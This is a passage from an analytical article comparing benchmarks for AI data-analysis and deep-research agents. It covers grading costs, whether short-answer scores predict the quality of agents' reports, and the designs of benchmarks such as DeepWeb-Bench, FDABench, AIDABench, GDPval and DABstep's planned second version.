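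| The same, with no reference | About 70,000 tokens |
| Drafting one DRACO rubric | 45 to 60 minutes of an expert's time |
| Reviewing the criteria for one task in *DeepResearch Bench II* | About three hours of experts' time |

Judging 100 reports at $0.13 each costs $13, much less than Egg and colleagues spent running o1 through DABstep. The most expensive judge Du and colleagues tested wasn't the best, and o4-mini, at $0.04 per report, agreed with experts almost as often as the judge they chose. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* similarly found that cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones once they had a detailed rubric.

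After one expert drafts a DRACO rubric, a second reviews it, and the designers then test it on Perplexity's own agent. If the agent scores above 90%, they send the task back for revision, which happened to about 45% of tasks. For *DeepResearch Bench II*, the successor to Du and colleagues' benchmark, experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing 9,430 criteria for 132 tasks. Most of this work happens only once, since the same rubric can grade every later agent.

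Human graders have to read a new set of reports for each new agent. Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with relevant expertise to grade 200 reports from four agents, with three people reading each report. A fifth agent would have required another 150 readings. OpenAI's GDPval still uses experts to compare finished work, but most of the benchmarks covered here use people mainly to write the criteria and to check the judge model on a sample.

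## Whether factoid scores predict the quality of open-ended work

Experts need hours to write a good rubric, and a benchmark of short answers avoids most of that work. If an agent's factoid score also showed how its reports would compare with other agents' reports, there would be little reason to grade the reports at all. The defence of narrow benchmarks runs roughly like this:

1. A good report needs correct values.
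2. Agents that get more values right also tend to be better at the rest of the work, such as choosing what to analyze, explaining it and drawing charts.
3. A factoid benchmark therefore ranks agents correctly, even though it leaves out the rest.

The conclusion is only about ranking, so the top-ranked agent could still write poor reports. Egg and colleagues don't make this argument for DABstep, but anyone who chooses an agent for analytical work by its DABstep score relies on a similar one.

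### How much depends on correct values

Reports depend heavily on correct values. Lei and colleagues sorted four models' failures on DAComp's report tasks by the stage where they occurred. On average, 59% were failures of execution and calculation, 21% of planning and 20% of interpretation. Factoid questions test calculation directly, and they also test some planning.

Small differences in accuracy also compound, because a report contains many values. Suppose a report has ten values and an agent's errors are independent. An agent that gets 91% of values right will write an error-free report 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰), while one that gets 88% right will do so 28% of the time, which is a gap of 11 points rather than three.

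An agent can still reach the right conclusion from a wrong figure, though. In the earlier example, steering customers towards cheaper cards was worthwhile only if the merchant's margin was below about 6.1%. An agent that miscalculated this threshold as 6.5% would score zero on a factoid question about it, but would still be right to advise a merchant with a 20% margin against steering.

### The same fact in a short answer and a long one

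The calculation with ten figures assumes that an agent is as accurate in a report as on single questions. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests this assumption on general knowledge, using SLAQ, a benchmark that covers 600 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, a language model wrote five factual questions and one longer request for all five facts. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions from memory, and a judge model marked the answers.

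All but the two smallest models were more accurate on the single questions. Each model was either right both times or wrong both times on 73% to 78% of the facts, but much of that agreement could be chance. A model that got 45% of the facts right in short answers and 40% in long ones would match on 51% of them by chance (0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60). For such a model, 75% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.5. Every model was wrong both times more often than it was right both times.

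In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Some of this decline may occur because later questions tend to concern more obscure details. Errors also clustered. The next answer was right 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row, and 57% of the time after four right ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, but difficult topics could produce the same pattern, since half of the topics come from rarely viewed pages. Whatever the cause, if agents' errors cluster like this in reports, more reports will be free of errors than the calculation above suggests, and the rest will contain more errors each.

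These results don't refute the defence, because the ranking stays the same if every model loses accuracy at about the same rate. They are stronger evidence against using a factoid score to estimate how many figures in a report will be right. The loss is probably smaller for a data agent, though, because it can compute a fee in code and copy it into the report instead of recalling it.

### Four models on three benchmarks

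The most direct test of the ranking comes from Wang and colleagues, whose study of charts also ran the same four models on three existing benchmarks. DSBench requires exact answers to questions from ModelOff, a financial modelling competition, and supplies spreadsheets, text and images. The other two are DAComp and the company data from DDR-Bench. These are the overall scores before the agents received any advice about analysis or charts:

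| Model | DSBench (exact answers) | DAComp (reports) | DDR-Bench (exploration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.98 | 82.23 | 61.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.70 | 73.24 | 59.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.45 | 69.84 | 56.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.47 | 54.32 | 44.82 |

All three benchmarks put the models in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation expresses this as a number:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

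Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks. Every d is zero, so ρ is 1, the highest possible value, for each pair of benchmarks.

This is what the defence predicts, but four models are too few to prove much. They have 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match DSBench's about 4% of the time. Some of the agreement is also built in, because accuracy makes up about 40% of the DAComp score. Much of it depends on Luna, which is last by a wide margin everywhere. Without Luna, there are only six possible orders, and a random ranking would match about 17% of the time.

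The other three models are within 2.5 points of each other on DSBench. Even if those scores covered all 540 tasks, which they don't, the standard error of a score near 90% would be about 1.3 points, as large as the gap between adjacent models. On DAComp the same three models are 12.4 points apart. The DSBench ranking is correct, but a company that looked only at those scores would see three nearly equal models and might choose the cheapest, although DeepSeek's reports scored much higher than Sonnet 5's.

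One older result fits the defence less well. For comparison, Wang and colleagues list a DDR-Bench score of 69.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported by the benchmark's designers. That score is higher than those of all four newer models and 12 points above Sonnet 5's. The paper doesn't give a DSBench score for Sonnet 4.5, but it would be surprising if the model led there too. The two studies used different agent software, which may explain part of the gap.

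Wang and colleagues' written advice to agents provides another test, because it changes an agent's work without changing the model. The advice raised scores by an average of 3.1 points on DAComp and 3.0 on DDR-Bench, but only 1.0 on DSBench, which grades exact answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.6 points on DAComp and 0.1 on DSBench, so a team that tracked only DSBench would have concluded that the advice did nothing for Sol. Wang and colleagues suggest that Sol had little room left to improve on DSBench. That explanation is fair, but it also means that a factoid benchmark can't detect better reports once agents have nearly solved it.

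### Uneven abilities within one model

The overall scores hide large differences between skills. On DAComp, Luna scored 46.61 for accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 52.55. That six-point gap would not lead a reader to expect the 55-point gap in visualization, where Luna scored 7.66 and Sonnet 5 scored 62.80.

Lei and colleagues' original experiments allow a better test of whether other skills rise with correctness, because they ran nine models in the same agent. These are the five most accurate:

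| Model | Accuracy | Readability | Analytical depth | Visualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.81 | 43.59 | 76.80 | 27.44 |
| Kimi-K2 | 33.56 | 62.20 | 63.75 | 14.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.97 | 37.25 | 35.00 | 11.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.30 | 51.60 | 35.75 | 13.40 |
| o3 | 29.54 | 25.24 | 23.81 | 7.32 |

Across all nine models, accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.92 with readability, 0.98 with depth and 0.97 with visualization. This is the best evidence that factoid scores predict the quality of open-ended work. Weak models did badly on all four measures, and the smallest, Qwen3-8B, scored below 1 on everything except accuracy.

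Among the four most accurate models, however, the rank correlation between accuracy and readability is zero. GPT-5 was the most accurate but ranked third for readability. o3 was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its readability score was less than half of Gemini's. Lei and colleagues call this "calculator behavior", meaning that o3 computes correct numbers but fails to turn them into readable insights. The pattern across all nine models is therefore little help to someone choosing an agent, who will usually be comparing the leading ones.

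The high correlations probably also make the defence look stronger than it is, since one judge model scored every skill on the same reports. DAComp's engineering tasks provide a more independent measure, since a program grades them by running the agent's code. The agent has to build or update a chain of programs that turns raw company data into clean tables. In the score used here, a table scores zero if any table it depends on is wrong.

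Across the seven models scored on both engineering and reports, the rank correlation with the report score is 0.89 for building a chain from scratch and 0.61 for updating an existing one. With so few models, the difference between those correlations could be due to chance. Qwen3-Coder, a model specialized for programming, came second at updating and fifth at reports. Lei and colleagues conclude that engineering and analysis are distinct capabilities. The 0.89 correlation is compatible with that conclusion, because distinct abilities can improve together as models get stronger.

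### DABstep's payment data, with reports instead of numbers

DSBench and DAComp use different data as well as different kinds of answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepAnalyze*, removed the first difference by building a benchmark of reports, DABStep-Research, from DABstep itself. It has five types of task:

- **Data preparation, data analysis and data insight** are three separate types, and their tasks give the agent explicit steps or goals.
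- **Report generation** gives it an outline to follow.
- **Open-ended data research** leaves the whole investigation to the agent.

Every task ends in a report, which a judge model scores for content and format. Liu and colleagues, who designed DDR-Bench, criticize such grading as subjective or indirect because its criteria include professional formatting and the presence of charts.

Of the two agents with results on both benchmarks, the one with the better factoid scores also wrote the preferred reports. On DABstep, DS-STAR answered 87.5% of the easy tasks and 45.2% of the hard ones correctly, compared with 70.8% and 32.8% for Zhang and colleagues' DeepAnalyze-8B. On DABStep-Research, judge models preferred the reports from DS-STAR's extended version, DS-STAR+, in more than 88% of cases.

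DS-STAR+ offers a plausible reason why factoid scores might predict the quality of open-ended work. According to Nam and colleagues, it splits an open-ended request into questions with definite answers and solves each one with DS-STAR. It then writes a report citing those answers, looks for gaps and asks more questions. An agent built this way needs to be good at factoid questions to write a good report, and Nam and colleagues partly attribute DS-STAR+'s result to DS-STAR's accuracy.

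They also reflect the stronger models behind DS-STAR+. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes its reports, while DeepAnalyze has only 8 billion parameters, so Gemini might well have written the preferred reports even if both agents had worked from the same numbers. With only two agents, the two rankings would agree half the time by chance.

The 88% also comes from judge models, not payment analysts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 saw each pair of reports in both orders, which deals with position bias but doesn't check whether the fees are right. One sample report from DS-STAR+ advises five merchants on reducing their fees and projects savings of €15,000 to €25,000 a year. Its methods section describes matching each payment to one fee rule, but DABstep's fees add up across all matching rules, so if that description is accurate, the report's totals are wrong. A judge with no reference answer could easily prefer this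 report because it is tidy and confidently written, with key findings and separate advice for each merchant. A factoid question about one merchant's fees would probably have exposed the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepAnalyze with proprietary models that could call tools. DeepAnalyze scored highest on all five types of task, while the proprietary models did markedly worse on fully open-ended research than on tasks with explicit steps or goals. Scores on DABstep's hard tasks would have predicted DeepAnalyze's lead, since it solved more than twice as many of them as o4-mini, the best model at launch, but scores on the easy tasks would have favored o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and several other proprietary models. Zhang and colleagues attribute DeepAnalyze's well-formatted reports to its training, which rewarded report quality directly.

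### Training on short answers

If other skills rose reliably with correctness, developers could get better reports by training agents on short questions, which a program can grade easily. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this doesn't work well for research agents, which search for sources and write long answers. The paper uses four benchmarks of long answers about science, health and general subjects to test several research agents that had been trained mainly on short questions.

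Two agents trained on short questions, Search-R1 and ASearcher, averaged only 14.9 and 10.3. Qwen3-8B, a general model with a simple retrieval system and no training as a research agent, averaged 36.5. But WebExplorer averaged 44.4 and Tongyi DeepResearch 50.0, so training on short questions doesn't always produce an agent that writes poor reports. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because these agents differ in size and underlying model, and none of them cites its sources, which lowers their scores on one of the benchmarks.

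In a controlled experiment, Shao and colleagues also fine-tuned three versions of the same model, one on a mixture of short and long examples, one on short examples only and one on long examples only. The version trained only on short examples scored substantially lower than the mixed version on all the long-answer benchmarks, so training on short answers alone did not reliably transfer to reports. Leaving out the short examples barely affected those scores but made the model worse at short questions.

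Shao and colleagues next trained the agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own outputs. They used only long questions and graded the answers with rubrics that changed during training. A language model compared several of the agent's answers to a question, then added criteria for strengths the rubric had missed and penalties for tricks such as copying sources word for word. To keep the rubric short, the training program retained the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones.

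The finished agent, DR Tulu, averaged 65.6 on the long-answer benchmarks, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. An early version also improved on short questions, although this stage had included none. The table shows five systems with both kinds of score:

| System | Short questions | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| QwQ-32B with simple retrieval | 33.8 | 41.9 |
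| Qwen3-8B as a search agent | 47.5 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 59.6 |

The rank correlation between factoid scores and long-answer scores is 0.7, but the two can move in opposite directions even for a single model. Turning Qwen3-8B into a search agent, which can decide for itself what to look up, raised its score on short questions by 20.7 points and lowered its score on long answers by 4.6. The long answers improved on the benchmark of scientific literature but got worse on the other three, falling from 33.3 to 18.2 on DeepResearch Bench. A developer who chose between the two set-ups by factoid score would have chosen the one with worse long answers on average.

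Changing how an agent writes can have an even larger effect. With the same underlying model, WebThinker, another research agent, averaged 28.9 on the long-answer benchmarks in its default mode and 50.2 in a mode designed for reports. Shao and colleagues observed the opposite problem in systems with a fixed report-writing procedure, which often applied it to simple factual questions.

A factoid score is therefore a better guide to the quality of open-ended work when comparing models that differ greatly in general ability than when comparing two versions of one agent. But developers make the second kind of comparison every time they change a prompt, a search tool or the training data.

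## Benchmark designs that try to keep both breadth and checkable answers

A developer comparing two versions of an agent needs to grade something closer to a finished report than a single number, but having people read every report is expensive. As a compromise, some groups grade only the findings, some ask for a table of short answers, and some use a different grader for each kind of output. Others pay experts to judge finished work.

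### Grading the findings and leaving the prose alone

Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, argue that broad search defines deep research more than writing a long report does. Their definition requires the agent to process a lot of information, typically at least 20 passages found through ten or more queries, and to do non-trivial reasoning in at least one step. The output is a list of claims, which can contain the sub-claims needed to derive them.

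LiveDRBench has 100 tasks of eight kinds. In one kind, the agent must identify a flight incident from a description of the conditions. In another, it must find existing literature that overlaps with a given research idea. The designers work backwards from papers and public reports to questions, much as BrowseComp's writers did from facts, so they can add questions as new papers appear.

The score combines precision and recall into a single figure, F1:

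F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The fee report graded earlier, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, would have an F1 of 0.67. Low precision or low recall reduces F1, so an agent can't score well by listing everything it finds. OpenAI's Deep Research had the best overall F1, 0.55, and scores on individual task types ranged from 0.02 to 0.72. The systems date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

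Java and colleagues also worked out the smallest set of searches that each task requires and checked how many of them the agents made. They counted searches that depended on an earlier result separately from those that opened a new line of inquiry.

| Agent | Necessary searches made | Dependent searches | Independent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.0% | 34 | 64 |
| DeepResearcher (open source) | 53.4% | 5 | 5 |
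| Perplexity Deep Research | 52.0% | 15 | 25 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 46.8% | 39 | 24 |

They conclude that breadth of search is the bottleneck. That fits OpenAI's result, but DeepResearcher used much less effort than Gemini and still covered more of the necessary searches, so searching more is not enough.

The design's weak point is its assumption that the claims can be separated from what the abstract calls "surface-level report generation". On DDR-Bench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet omitted many of the facts in its notes from its final reports. A grader who read only the notes would have credited it with findings that were missing from the reports. The method also requires designers to know the right claims in advance, so it can't be used to grade most recommendations.

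*Mr.LHDR* (2026) grades intermediate results too, but keeps a short final answer and puts images among the evidence. Each of its 102 items has a checklist of conclusions that the agent needs to reach along the way, about 12 per item. DABstep could use something similar to give partial credit for attempts like the one on Belles_cookbook_store, where the agent got most of the steps right. However, an agent could lose credit for a sound route that the designers didn't foresee. *Mr.LHDR*'s designers try to limit this by listing only conclusions they consider necessary.

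### A complete table as the answer

A program can also check an answer much larger than a single number. In *DataSpace*, the agent gets a question and a folder of files and must return a complete table. The benchmark has 410 tasks and 7,439 files, including databases, long documents, PDFs and videos. It was the official benchmark for the data-agent competition at KDD Cup 2026, a yearly data-mining contest.

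For the finance manager, such a task might be to list every merchant whose fees rose in March and by how much, when some of the fee rules are in a PDF. The agent has to work out which merchants belong in the table as well as the amounts. The scoring program uses no judge model. It matches columns regardless of their headings, ignores harmless differences in data type and precision, and compares the rows.

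Under strict comparison, one wrong cell fails the whole answer, so small error rates compound as answers get longer. An agent that gets each cell right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 20-cell table without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A single total would hide some of those mistakes, for instance when two errors cancel out, so a correct table is better evidence that the whole calculation was right.

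The best accuracy across six models and five harnesses is 66.34%. Changing the harness while keeping the same model moved accuracy by 15.36 points, and the harness also has a large effect on DABstep. All six models did worse when they had to join tables or combine evidence from different media.

This design restores nearly all the inputs that DABstep excludes, but much less of the output. The question still specifies what the table should contain. An agent that found two defensible ways to divide a fee increase between its causes would have to guess which one the designers had chosen.

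### DeepWeb-Bench: 64 answers per task

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also requires a table, but it scores each cell separately and allows partial credit. Each of the 100 tasks has eight rows, for comparable entities such as companies, and eight columns of questions, for a total of 6,400 cells. In a task about Chinese electric-car makers, one column covers gross profit per vehicle and another covers the company's exposure to European tariffs. The agent searches the web and reads pages and PDFs. It has 30 minutes per task, or about 28 seconds per cell.

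Only one column in each task asks for a value that a document states directly. Four require a calculation from several published figures, two ask about a scenario or projection, and one tests how the agent handles conflicting or missing evidence. Some values aren't public at all, and for those cells the scoring is different:

| Score | If the value can be established | If the value isn't public |
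|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value and derivation within tolerance | "Not available", with a justification |
| 0.5 | Partly correct, such as the right range with no derivation | A wide range, with the method of estimation |
| 0.25 | A marginally relevant attempt | No rule stated |
| 0 | Anything else | Any precise value |

In the right-hand column, models have to decide how sure to be, which factoid questions usually don't require. One cell concerned a figure that the company doesn't disclose. Qwen 3.6 Plus took a precise number from an anonymous blog and scored 0. Claude Opus 4.7 explained that the figure was unavailable and scored 1, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wide range and scored 0.5.

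The cell for the carmaker BYD's gross profit per vehicle shows how partial credit works. The reference answer uses car revenue of 602 billion yuan, a gross margin of 20.2% and 4.27 million deliveries:

602 billion × 20.2% / 4.27 million ≈ 28,500 yuan

GPT-5.5 found all three numbers but applied the margin to BYD's total revenue of 777 billion yuan, which gives about 36,800, and scored 0.5. The same answer would have scored zero on DABstep, and nobody could have identified the error from the number alone. Here the agent has to show its derivation, so the mistake is easy to find.

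The same goes for mistakes by the designers. The paper describes GPT-5.5's answer as 34% below the reference, but the published figures put it 29% above. The 6,400 reference answers often combine several sources and probably contain other mistakes. Xie and colleagues publish the sources and derivations, so others can at least look for them.

#### What a score of 33% means

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, scored 33.37%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 31.84%. The nine models averaged 27.17%. An agent that made a marginally relevant attempt at every ordinary cell, and got none of them right, would score 25% on those cells. A score of 33.37% could therefore mean that a third of the answers were fully correct and the rest worthless, or that 11% were fully correct and the rest marginal. A breakdown of how often an agent received each mark would be more useful to a buyer than the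 average.

Two annotators classified 500 failing cells by cause:

| Cause of failure | Top four models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Combined the right inputs incorrectly | 31% | 24% |
| Gave a precise value that the evidence didn't support | 22% | 38% |
| Chose between sources without saying so | 18% | 14% |
| Drifted from the scope of the question | 15% | 12% |
| Failed to find a public source | 14% | 12% |

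Xie and colleagues' conclusion that finding information is not the bottleneck may be too strong. In the columns that ask only for a directly published value, the models averaged 32.83%, less than seven points above their average for the calculation columns. Agents apparently often reach a relevant source but take the wrong figure from it.

Results also vary by industry. The models averaged 83.07% on luxury goods and 14.67% on mortgage investment trusts, whose financial disclosures are less standardized. A company that wants to use an agent for payments analysis can't infer much from the overall average.

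A GPT-5.5 judge grades the cells, and it agreed strongly with human graders on a sample of 200 (kappa 0.82), helped by narrow rules for each cell. But GPT-5.5 also powers the top-ranked agent, which leads by only 1.5 points. Even with a high overall kappa, the judge could slightly favor its own model's answers, so I would treat the first two places as a tie. Such a bias is less likely to explain the much larger gap to Kimi K2.6, which came last with 16.79%.

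The agent still doesn't choose the companies or the questions, and it doesn't have to say what the finished table means for an investor.

### Several kinds of task, several graders

*FDABench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines questions that a program can grade with reports that a judge model has to grade. It has 579 single-choice questions, 760 multiple-choice questions where the agent has to select every correct option, and 668 reports.

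The designers started from questions in four existing benchmarks, including DABstep, and added more than 1,600 files, among them PDFs, images, audio and video. A language-model agent drafted the tasks and six experts reviewed them. The designers rejected any task that could be solved from the database alone or from the other files alone, a check similar to the control that removes the image from a chart question. Such tasks made up nearly half of all rejections, which shows how easily a benchmark can include extra material that its tasks don't require.

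In one report task, the agent has to analyze bourbon sales per person in Iowa and assess how the state's regulation of liquor distribution affects seasonal drinking. This is much closer to an analyst's work than finding a single total, but it also invites a causal claim that the data may not support. If the same rules applied all year, Iowa sales alone could hardly show how they affect seasonal drinking.

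A report's score is the average of four parts with equal weight. The database query counts as right or wrong, and a judge model gives 0, 0.5 or 1 each for the use of outside evidence, the logic and the completeness of the report. Two quite different reports can therefore get the same score:

| | Query | Outside evidence | Logic | Completeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers, persuasive report | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
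| Right numbers, weaker discussion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

A manager about to change her prices would be much better off with the second report.

#### Another test of whether short answers predict reports

FDABench tests the same models on both kinds of task, so its results bear on whether factoid scores predict the quality of reports. These are five of the 12 models, in a set-up where the agent calls tools directly without planning first:

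| Model | Choice questions correct | Report score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 58.3% | 0.465 |
| GPT-5 | 53.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.3% | 0.400 |
| CodeStral-2508 | 26.1% | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 0.525 |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.02. In the designers' three other set-ups, the correlation is 0.33 when agents plan first, 0.50 when several agents share the work and −0.52 when an agent reviews its own work.

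These correlations are far below DAComp's, which came from a single judge model scoring every skill on the same reports. In FDABench, a program grades the choice questions against their own answer key. The difference supports the suspicion that DAComp's correlations overstate how useful factoid scores are.

These numbers support only cautious conclusions, though. When several agents share the work, 11 of the 12 report scores lie between 0.395 and 0.422, so the ranking depends on tiny differences. Oddly, CodeStral, a model specialized for programming, also wrote the highest-scoring reports in three of the four set-ups. It may be good at structured analysis, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or the rubric may reward something other than a useful report.

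#### Charts and spreadsheets as answers

Some useful work, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, requires no prose. *AIDABENCH* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 603 tasks collected from people who work with data in areas such as finance, sales and human resources. Almost all the input files are spreadsheets or similar tables, and a few are PDFs or text documents. A typical file task might be to remove duplicate records, keeping the first of each, and return the corrected file.

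Each kind of output has its own judge model:

| Output | Share of tasks | Judge model | How it grades | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 37.5% | QwQ-32B | Right or wrong against a reference | Over 95% |
| Chart | 19.2% | Gemini 3 Pro | Checklists for correctness and readability | Over 90% |
| Spreadsheet | 43.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Compares the file with a reference by running code | Over 95% |

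For charts, correctness has a weight of 0.7 and readability 0.3. A chart that meets four of five correctness criteria and three of five readability criteria scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. A perfectly readable chart that fails every correctness criterion scores 0.30. These weights give attractive but wrong work much less credit than FDABench's equal weights do.

The spreadsheet judge checks the file's structure first, then its contents, then specific requirements such as which duplicate the agent kept. It checks only a sample of the cells in large files, so it could miss a few wrong values.

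Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, with 59.43 on a single attempt and 70.78 when only the best of three attempts counted. Its score for answers rose slightly, from 68.58 to 72.12, while its score for files rose much more, from 49.43 to 66.28. It could often produce a correct file but not reliably, and a user without a reference file wouldn't know which of the three to keep. These scores predate the current models, but a benchmark of short answers would largely miss that kind of inconsistency.

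Two of the models used as judges also scored suspiciously well when they were tested. Sonnet 4.5 had the best score for spreadsheets, which it judges, and Gemini 3 Pro had the best chart score over three attempts. Sonnet also led on the questions graded by QwQ-32B, a model from another company, so its lead may well be genuine. Rescoring the charts and files with a judge from a different model family would be a fairly inexpensive way to check.

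### Paying experts to judge finished work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index place few restrictions on the files a task includes or the work an agent produces, and human graders judge the work. Their launch results are from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then, so those results are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The results still show how much the choice of tasks matters.

OpenAI built GDPval from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch. Experts who didn't know which work was the model's rated its work as good as or better than a human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

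The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects from freelance work. One involves building an interactive dashboard of data from the World Happiness Report, and others involve animation or architectural design. Evaluators thought a client would accept the work of Manus, the best agent at launch, on only 2.5% of projects.

Agents of the same generation matched professionals almost half the time on one benchmark and one time in forty on the other. Both figures can be right, because the projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer and often need specialized software. But neither figure measures how well agents do professional work in general, even though both benchmarks use realistic tasks and expert graders.

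OpenAI also tested an automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader is therefore nearly as good as another expert, like the judge in *DeepResearch Bench*, but developers can't learn from a preference what was wrong with the losing report.

*MKA* (2026), published in November, gives each task professional input files, a finished product made by a person and a rubric. In one task, a workforce planning analyst audits a department's staffing data. In another, a specialist in geographic data screens a council's rooftops for solar panels. The company Artificial Analysis runs all models in the same harness and publishes the results on a leaderboard. Once experts have written the rubrics, evaluating new agents doesn't require new comparisons with a professional's work.

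Its 200 scored tasks are private, and the designers have published ten others with their files and rubrics. Keeping the scored tasks private makes it much harder to prepare for the test the way MotherDuck did for DABstep, but it also means outsiders can't check those tasks for errors. By contrast, anyone can check DeepWeb-Bench's answers, but an agent that searches the web may eventually find them there.

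### DABstep's second version

In the article that launched DABstep, Egg and colleagues predicted that agents would eventually solve the benchmark in its original form, and promised to build on it with "full backwards compatibility". In August 2026 Adyen and Hugging Face announced on the leaderboard page that version 2 would launch "in the coming weeks", but gave no details of its contents. It seems not to have come out by early December.

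The plans from 2025 are therefore the best available guide. They go well beyond the PDFs and charts that the paper mentions. The launch article describes data too large to fit in memory, rule bulletins that change over time, and similar rules that vary between card schemes. It also proposes questions about why banks refuse payments and why customers abandon a purchase at the security check, so that agents would have to balance several goals.

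Many of these additions would fit the existing scoring program:

| Planned addition | Can a program check a short answer? |
|---|---|
| PDF manuals and changing bulletins | Yes, if the question fixes the date |
| Reading a chart | Yes, with a suitable tolerance |
| Balancing fees, fraud and refused payments | Only if the question fixes how much each one matters |
| Drawing a chart | No, this needs a checklist like AIDABench's |
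| Asking the user for clarification | Only the final answer, and someone or something has to reply to the agent |
| Exploring data and synthesizing findings | Partly, through a list of claims or a table |

Adding PDFs could also make DABstep hard again. Databricks found that agents without special preparation averaged 26.0% on the second version of OfficeQA Pro.

Keeping the old questions in the main score for backwards compatibility could be a problem, since several teams already have code or notes that handle them. Scoring the new tasks separately would avoid confusing an agent's ability with its preparation for the old questions.

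### The designs compared

All the benchmarks below give the agent a question or a brief, so unlike DDR-Bench, they don't test whether it can decide for itself what is worth investigating.

| Benchmark | Input | Output | Grader | Main cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DABstep | Text and tables | One short answer | Program | Writing questions with a unique answer | Images, explanation, advice |
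| LiveDRBench | The open web | List of claims | Precision and recall against known claims | Working back from new papers and reports | Writing, advice |
| *DataSpace* | Databases, documents, PDFs, video | Complete table | Program | Preparing the files and full reference tables | Choice of what to report, explanation |
| DeepWeb-Bench | Web pages and PDFs | 64 values with derivations | Judge model with rules for each cell | Researching 6,400 reference answers | Interpretation of the table |
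| FDABench | Databases, documents, web, images, audio, video | Choices or a report | Program for choices, mainly a judge model for reports | Expert review of the drafted tasks | Wrong numbers cost a report too little |
| AIDABench | Mostly spreadsheets | Answer, chart or spreadsheet | Three judge models | One to two hours to annotate and check each task | Long reports, advice |
| GDPval | Professional reference files | Finished work | Experts compare it with a professional's | Expert time for every new agent | Reasons for a preference |
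| Remote Labor Index | Freelance project files | Finished project | People judge whether a client would accept it | Evaluators' time for every new agent | Credit for partly usable work |
| *MKA* | Professional files in many formats | Finished work | Rubric | Making the reference products and rubrics | Outside scrutiny of the private tasks |
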